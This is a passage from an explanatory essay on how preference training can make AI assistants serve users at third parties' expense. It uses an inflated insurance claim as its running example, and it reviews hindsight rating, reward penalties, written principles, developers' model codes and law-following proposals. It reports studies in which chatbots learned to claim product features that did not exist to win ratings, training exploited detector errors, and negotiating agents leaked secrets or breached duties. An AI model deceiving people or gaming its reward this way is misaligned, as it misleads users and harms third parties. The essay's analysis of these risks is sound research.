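A rule chosen in this way applies to letters in general, so a developer could write it into annotators' instructions or give it to an AI judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes a variant of Constitutional AI in which a representative outside group, instead of the developer, chooses the principles the AI applies. People who rate individual letters could also work behind a partial veil. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* connects Rawls's idea with deliberate ignorance, the practice of keeping decision-makers from seeing information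 that could bias them. An annotator could read the list of damaged items and the letter without learning whether the tenant or the insurer had asked for the review. This might reduce the annotator's loyalty to the user, but it can't work for tenants who rate their own letters.

### Asking the people who pay

The insurer has good reason to reject the inflated letter, so a developer could ask the insurer's staff to rate it. No published experiment seems to have had the people harmed by an assistant's answers rate those answers for training. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how assistants built for one user affect other people, calls those people "non-users". They never operate the assistant but can appear in what it is told, be picked up by its sensors at home or, like the insurer, receive its messages.

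Developers would still have to combine the insurer's ratings with everyone else's. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that improvised methods can marginalise whole groups, and calls for more research on voting rules. Simply pooling the ratings would give the insurer very little influence, while the balanced-approval rule of Stray and colleagues would give it as much influence as all the tenants combined.

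Developers could also mistake a useful dissenter for a problem. By the measure of Wojtowicz and colleagues, an honest insurer has a negative externality on tenants who want the camera. A developer who cleaned the data by dropping raters with negative externalities would remove the only rater who objected to the fraud.

Injured parties also have their own interests. A claims manager might mark down even the firm but truthful letter asking for $900, because it costs the insurer money. Training on those ratings could make an assistant too timid to help tenants get what they are owed. It would be safer to ask insurance staff for facts than for ratings. They know what laptops cost and which claims look padded, so they could answer questions that ordinary annotators can't. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* makes the related, more general point that often only people in the right position can foresee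 how a decision will hurt them.

For private requests, where the injured party doesn't know about the conversation, a developer could have an AI model play that party. *Fair Agents* (2026) describes a tourism recommender that instructs several AI agents to represent different interests. The paper objects that such methods assume developers can write down what each party values, and says researchers have paid too little attention to finding out. An AI playing the insurer would probably object to the camera, but one playing a tenant's former partner would have to guess what that person cares about, perhaps after hearing only the tenant's side.

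### Rating after the outcome is known

Raters usually judge an answer before they know what it will lead to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this encourages models to raise false hopes, since a customer who expects a purchase to go well gives the chatbot a good rating. They propose showing raters what happened, or a simulation of what would probably happen, before asking for a rating.

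Researchers trained small Llama chatbots to advise customers who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. A larger Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. When customers rated the chatbot immediately, their simulated satisfaction rose during training but their real benefit fell, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. When they rated it after the purchase, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

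The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
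| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their first ratings could not have revealed which one was deceiving them. The method therefore works well against deception of the user. But it was designed to do little for anyone else, since its measure of real benefit leaves out third parties. The measure is −1 if the product lacks the required feature, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and, if the product is suitable, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

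Hindsight could make the ratings worse when misconduct favours the user. Before sending the inflated letter, a tenant may worry that the insurer will ask for a receipt, but that worry is gone once the $2,400 arrives. Suppose the insurer catches one inflated claim in ten and then refuses to pay anything, and tenants rate letters only by what they received. They would prefer the inflated letter 90% of the time. At a $\beta$ of 1, training on those ratings would raise the share of inflated claims from 5% to 32%. If tenants preferred the inflated letter 60% of the time, the share would rise to 7.3%.

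If the insurer caught six in ten, the same ratings would reduce inflation to 3.4%. Ratings that tenants give in hindsight would therefore teach the model how well insurers check claims. They would also favour the frauds hardest to detect, since a false claim for a camera is more likely to succeed than one for a grand piano.

A developer could include the insurer's loss in the outcome that raters see, perhaps with the resulting rise in other customers' premiums. Liang and colleagues did not test anything like this. The added information would probably not sway the tenants, judging by the dictators in Klockmann and colleagues' experiments. Independent annotators seem more promising because they don't receive the $2,400 and would see only that someone else paid for a camera that never existed.

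Some evidence suggests that showing raters information beforehand can change their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one with faster driving and the other with more cautious driving. Some participants had first seen the car drive well, and others had seen it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video. The analysis covered only 46 people in each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The videos changed people's beliefs about the car's abilities rather than how much they cared about pedestrians.

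Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same technique to manipulate raters by choosing what to show them. They recommend showing raters a representative sample of the model's behaviour. For the insurance letters, that would mean including truthful claims along with the padded ones, and what the insurer paid in each case. Raters who had seen only the worst frauds might distrust every tenant who asks for the full $900.

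## Correcting the reward and setting limits on loyalty to the user

A developer can also leave the tenants' ratings as they are and change how training uses them. It can subtract points from any response that a detector marks as misconduct, or reward the model for following written rules, whatever users think of the result. Either way, the developer decides which conduct is acceptable, a decision that raters used to make. Overriding the raters is easy to defend when the model has invented a camera, but harder when it has negotiated toughly.

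### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would keep training from making sycophancy more common. They call this Theorem 6, and it carries over to any trait that a detector can mark as present or absent, because the proof uses nothing else about the trait. For the insurance letters, let $A(y)$ be 1 if letter $y$ inflates the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The developer trains on a corrected reward,

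$$r_{\text{corr}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y)$$

and sets the penalty $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of the weight $e^{\beta r}$ over the inflated letters that the base policy writes, and $m_0$ is the same average over its truthful letters.

In the insurance example, raters choose the inflated letter 60% of the time, so $m_1$ is $1.5^{\beta}$ times $m_0$. The logarithm of that ratio is $0.405\beta$, and dividing by $\beta$ gives a penalty of 0.405. This cancels the reward gap, so the inflation rate stays at 5% however hard the developer optimises. Without the penalty, it would reach 28.6% at a $\beta$ of 5. If the raters were independent annotators who chose the inflated letter only 30% of the time, the logarithm would be negative and the penalty would be zero. The correction would therefore not interfere with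 training that already discourages fraud.

Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce that keeps it from inflating letters more often than the base policy. They measure the change by KL divergence, which splits into two parts. One comes from changing the overall share of inflated letters, and the other from changing the relative probabilities of letters within the inflated group or within the truthful group. Changes within a group add to the divergence without reducing inflation, so the smallest change includes none. It lowers the share of inflated letters to 5%, the base policy's rate, and no further, because a larger reduction would add divergence that the constraint doesn't require. Subtracting the same amount from every inflated letter's reward has exactly this effect, and the model keeps what it learned from the ratings about layout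 and tone.

The correction controls the total share of inflated letters but not which items they add. In the earlier example, where nine in ten inflated letters add a camera and one in ten adds a grand piano, the penalty is 0.30 at a $\beta$ of 1 and 0.38 at a $\beta$ of 5. At the higher $\beta$, cameras replace the pianos, so the share of letters with a plausible fraud rises from 4.5% to 5%.

The penalty also doesn't reduce the fraud that was there before training. Keeping sycophancy from increasing may be a reasonable goal, but it's hard to see why a developer would accept insurance fraud in one letter in twenty. A penalty of 1 instead of 0.405 would cut the rate to about 0.3% at a $\beta$ of 5, though a larger penalty also makes every mistake by the detector more harmful.

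Those mistakes are probably the main obstacle. Shapira and colleagues suggest several ways to build a detector, such as asking a language model to judge each response or training a simple probe on the policy's internal activations. They expect any of these to be noisy, since people often convey a stance through selective framing, and they warn that training may exploit the errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of inflated letters, never flags a truthful one, and triggers a penalty of 0.405. At a $\beta$ of 5, inflation still rises from 5% to 10.9%, and about two thirds of the inflated letters are of a kind the detector misses. At a $\beta$ of 10, it rises to 39%. A detector that flags firm but truthful letters would teach the assistant to ask for less than the tenant is owed.

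Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation at scale and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the *average* rate across prompts at its starting level. It would not correct the targeting described earlier, where the few tenants who welcomed fraud got far more inflated letters while the average over all tenants fell. Because the average already meets the constraint, the single penalty would be zero. A penalty calculated for the receptive tenants alone would be 2.20.

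Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They point to an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. So penalties of this kind can work, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference learning than a cruder one.

### Rewards based on written principles

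Unlike a penalty, which targets one named kind of misconduct, written principles can cover many at once. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* showed in 2022 how to turn such principles into a reward. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using short principles. An AI judge then compared pairs of answers, each time applying one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic trained a reward model on these judgments of harm and on people's judgments of helpfulness.

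Under this arrangement, the tenant no longer decides whether the camera is acceptable, but people's views of what makes a letter helpful still affect the reward. How much weight those views can have without encouraging fraud depends on how strongly the judge objects. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of the tenants' ratings and the score of a judge applying a rule against invented losses. The ratings favour the inflated letter by 0.405. The judge rejects that letter 90% of the time, which favours the honest one by 2.20. Training then makes inflation rarer as long as the ratings have less than about 84% of the weight.

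That is a comfortable margin, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for supervision by explicit rules. But the margin exists only for fraud that the judge detects. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the judge that filtered conversations let borderline cases through, and the chatbot learned from them.

Newer methods teach a model the rules directly. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns the text of safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. The model learns these policies during training, whereas researchers in the dice experiments added guardrail messages to finished models. Neither method guarantees that a model will obey. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models don't yet fully behave as intended. Training can accidentally teach the opposite of a rule,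 and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, it might learn to refuse when a tenant asks it to include a false item, but not learn to avoid adding false items on its own.

### What developers tell their models about other people

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. It gives the most authority to the company's fixed rules, then to instructions from businesses that build on the model, then to the user's instructions. In an edition published a year before the latest update, OpenAI (2025) raised the central problem of how an assistant should respond to a user who wants help harming another person. It answered that the model should obey unless a higher-ranked rule forbids it. The fixed rules were mostly prohibitions, covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking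 the law.

On paper, the rule about the law protects the insurer more than truthfulness does, because OpenAI's March 2026 account treated truthfulness as a default that a user can override by explicit instruction. A tenant who only asks for help with a claim has not overridden that default, so the model should not add the camera. If the tenant asks for the camera to be included, the default may no longer apply, and the model has to recognise that the letter would be fraudulent.

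The update of 29 October 2026 reorganised this guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the need for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. Two of the values extend to people other than the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

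The details are less clearly in third parties' favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI's stated purpose for its fixed rules now emphasises legal violations and private information more, and physical harm less. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the fixed level to the user's level, where a user can explicitly override it. That rule is relevant to cases like the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, because OpenAI's guidance on side effects favours reversible actions and avoiding bad surprises. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although an AI model consulted on the point answered that it made no practical difference.

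OpenAI also added a passage warning models against optimising for immediate approval. Models should consider how a user might react after more thought or after noticing overlooked consequences. They may raise these points but should leave the decision to the user. This could stop someone from sending an angry email, but it is less likely to stop a tenant who has thought carefully about the $1,500 and still wants it. Another addition forbids models to get around a restriction by delegating the task. It would matter more if an agent tried to have a second agent write the fraudulent letter.

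Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the October update widened the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a highly ethical professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic's ban on deception also covers false impressions created with true statements, which is how most of the deceptive agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated office misled people.

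Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone asks it to do. This distinction fits the insurance case because a model that adds the camera on its own initiative both invents the lie and tells it, while the tenant at most accepts it.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 puts human control first. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. An agent that followed the code would give up the tenant's extra $1,500 if getting it meant working around a rule. An insurer would then be protected only if such a rule existed. Anthropic, by contrast, expects its model to consider the other party even where no specific rule applies.

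### The case for taking the user's side

People hire lawyers and agents to take their side. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests AI negotiators on duties that American agency law imposes on human agents. Agents must not accept terms below the limit their client set, and they must stay within their authority, keep the client's secrets, be candid, and pursue the client's interests diligently. The test has 1,764 scenarios, in which the AI deals with insurers, landlords, refund desks and others.

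Keeping a client's secret can greatly improve the client's outcome. A simple rule-based negotiator captured, on average, 70% of the gain available to its client. When Liu added one sentence revealing the lowest offer the client would accept, the negotiator captured nothing, because the simulated opponent offered exactly that amount and refused to go higher. Real opponents may be less ruthless, as Liu acknowledges, but an assistant that volunteered such information out of fairness would be a poor representative.

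The 17 freely available models in the test were often poor representatives. They revealed the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and 48% of all the agreements they reached breached at least one duty, so too little loyalty is evidently a problem as well. But a test like this would make a dangerous reward, because a model could lie to an insurer throughout and still get a perfect score. Liu includes making no false factual claims on the client's behalf among an agent's duties, but did not score claims to the opponent in this version.

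The other main argument for loyalty is that AI companies shouldn't impose their moral views on users. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, it wants a model to write a business plan for a tobacco company when asked, and counts it as a violation if the model first demands an ethical justification. Selling tobacco kills people other than the user, but it is legal, and an AI company that used its chatbot to block lawful businesses would have a great deal of power over its users.

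This argument works best where people reasonably disagree. Hardly anyone defends insurance fraud as a moral view that deserves respect, and the tenant, who just wants the money, probably doesn't either.

### Duties to everyone else and to the law

The professional comparison also supports limits on loyalty. A lawyer may argue for a client but may not invent evidence, and under American law an agent who defrauds someone on a client's orders is liable along with the client. A human agent can therefore tell a client that they would both get into trouble. An AI model can't give this reason for itself, because it has no licence to lose and can't be sent to prison.

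O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) build on this difference in *Law-Following AI*. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will break the law for whoever controls them. They propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core criminal and constitutional law, even when the user orders them to. The dice experiments give this worry some support, since GPT-4 obeyed requests for full cheating far more often than human agents did.

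Their proposal also answers much of the objection about imposed morality. Legislatures wrote the law against insurance fraud, and both tenants and insurers could influence those legislatures, so a developer who enforces the law isn't imposing a private view. The proposal works less well where laws are vague, unjust or different between countries, and for the large amount of harm that is legal.

Suppose that the insurer disputes the laptop's value and offers $600, and that the tenant would privately settle for $700. In a separate case, a user wants a speech in favour of rent control. The table compares what an assistant would do if it followed each principle alone.

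| Request | Serve the user | Refuse illegal acts | Never deceive others for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a camera the tenant never owned | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Demand $900 and keep the $700 secret | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Tell the insurer that the tenant won't accept less than $900 | Helps | Usually helps | Refuses |
| Write a one-sided speech with accurate facts | Helps | Helps | Helps |
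| Add an invented statistic to the speech | Helps | Often helps | Refuses |

The inflated claim is easy to judge, because a ban on illegal acts and a ban on deception both rule it out. Keeping the tenant's limit secret is nearly as easy to defend. The insurer might have saved $200 by knowing the limit, but it had no right to know it, and the tenant did lose $900.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about the $900 bluff. It is false, and the insurer may pay more because of it, but experienced negotiators expect such statements and discount them. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, but under an official comment, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such a fact. Anthropic's standard is stricter and seems to rule the bluff out. OpenAI's value of care includes following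 professional norms, which could be a reason to allow it. Forbidding the bluff puts the tenant at some disadvantage against an insurer whose negotiator can bluff, but a developer who allows it has to explain to the model why this falsehood is acceptable and a false price for the rug is not.

A decent explanation is that the insurer can protect itself against a bluff by making a lower offer and waiting, but has to investigate the claim to expose a false price. Both sides also know that bluffing is part of bargaining. Neither point applies when an AI speaks to someone who doesn't realise they are negotiating, so a permission to bluff would need to be narrow.

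The political speech can be one-sided, since listeners know that a speaker at a rally has a side, and opponents can reply. OpenAI lets users choose the point of view of a text, and Anthropic doesn't count persuasive writing as lying when a user has asked for it. An invented statistic is a problem because listeners will take it as fact. A ban on illegal acts often wouldn't prevent this, since American law tolerates many false political statements. This is the clearest case for a duty of honesty that goes beyond the law.

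Scale can also change the answer. In 2025, OpenAI committed not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left this and the other red lines unchanged. One speech about rent control is ordinary politics, but fifty thousand versions of it, each playing on a particular voter's fears, could fall under that prohibition even if every sentence were true.

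### Who writes the principles

Whoever writes the rules takes over some of the raters' power and may have interests of their own. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed wording and public feedback has led to many changes. *Constitutional AI*, from Anthropic, admits that its principles were chosen in a fairly ad hoc way and hopes that a wider group will revise them. None of these procedures guarantees a role for the people whom users might harm.

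The writers don't personally collect the tenant's $1,500, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but their employer sells its product to the tenant. An AI company doesn't choose its rules behind a veil of ignorance, because it knows it has subscribers to keep, and strict rules can send some users to more permissive models. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it gives businesses wide latitude partly because those that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. OpenAI faces the same market pressure. Insurers also buy AI services, which gives AI companies some incentive to consider their interests too, but a landlord or a former partner has no such leverage.

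A company's self-interest can also protect third parties. One of the Model Spec's stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm. A chatbot that routinely padded insurance claims would lead to lawsuits and bad press, so the company has its own reasons to prevent this. Those reasons are weaker for harms that are legal, spread across many people or hard to trace, such as a slightly misleading reference for a flat. OpenAI has also promised to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This should stop the company from exploiting users for profit, but it doesn't protect third parties when a user gains by harming them.

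Unlike ratings, published rules let people outside the conversation check how a model should behave. An insurer never sees the tenant's chat or the thumbs-up that followed it, but it can read the developer's rules, try the burst-pipe request itself and complain if a camera appears in the claim. OpenAI similarly argues that a public target helps people tell whether a model's behavior is intended or a mistake, and it has released a set of test scenarios to measure how well its models comply. How useful such rules are depends on whether they settle hard cases. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do when its values conflict. The $900 bluff would be a more useful example than another request for help making a bomb.
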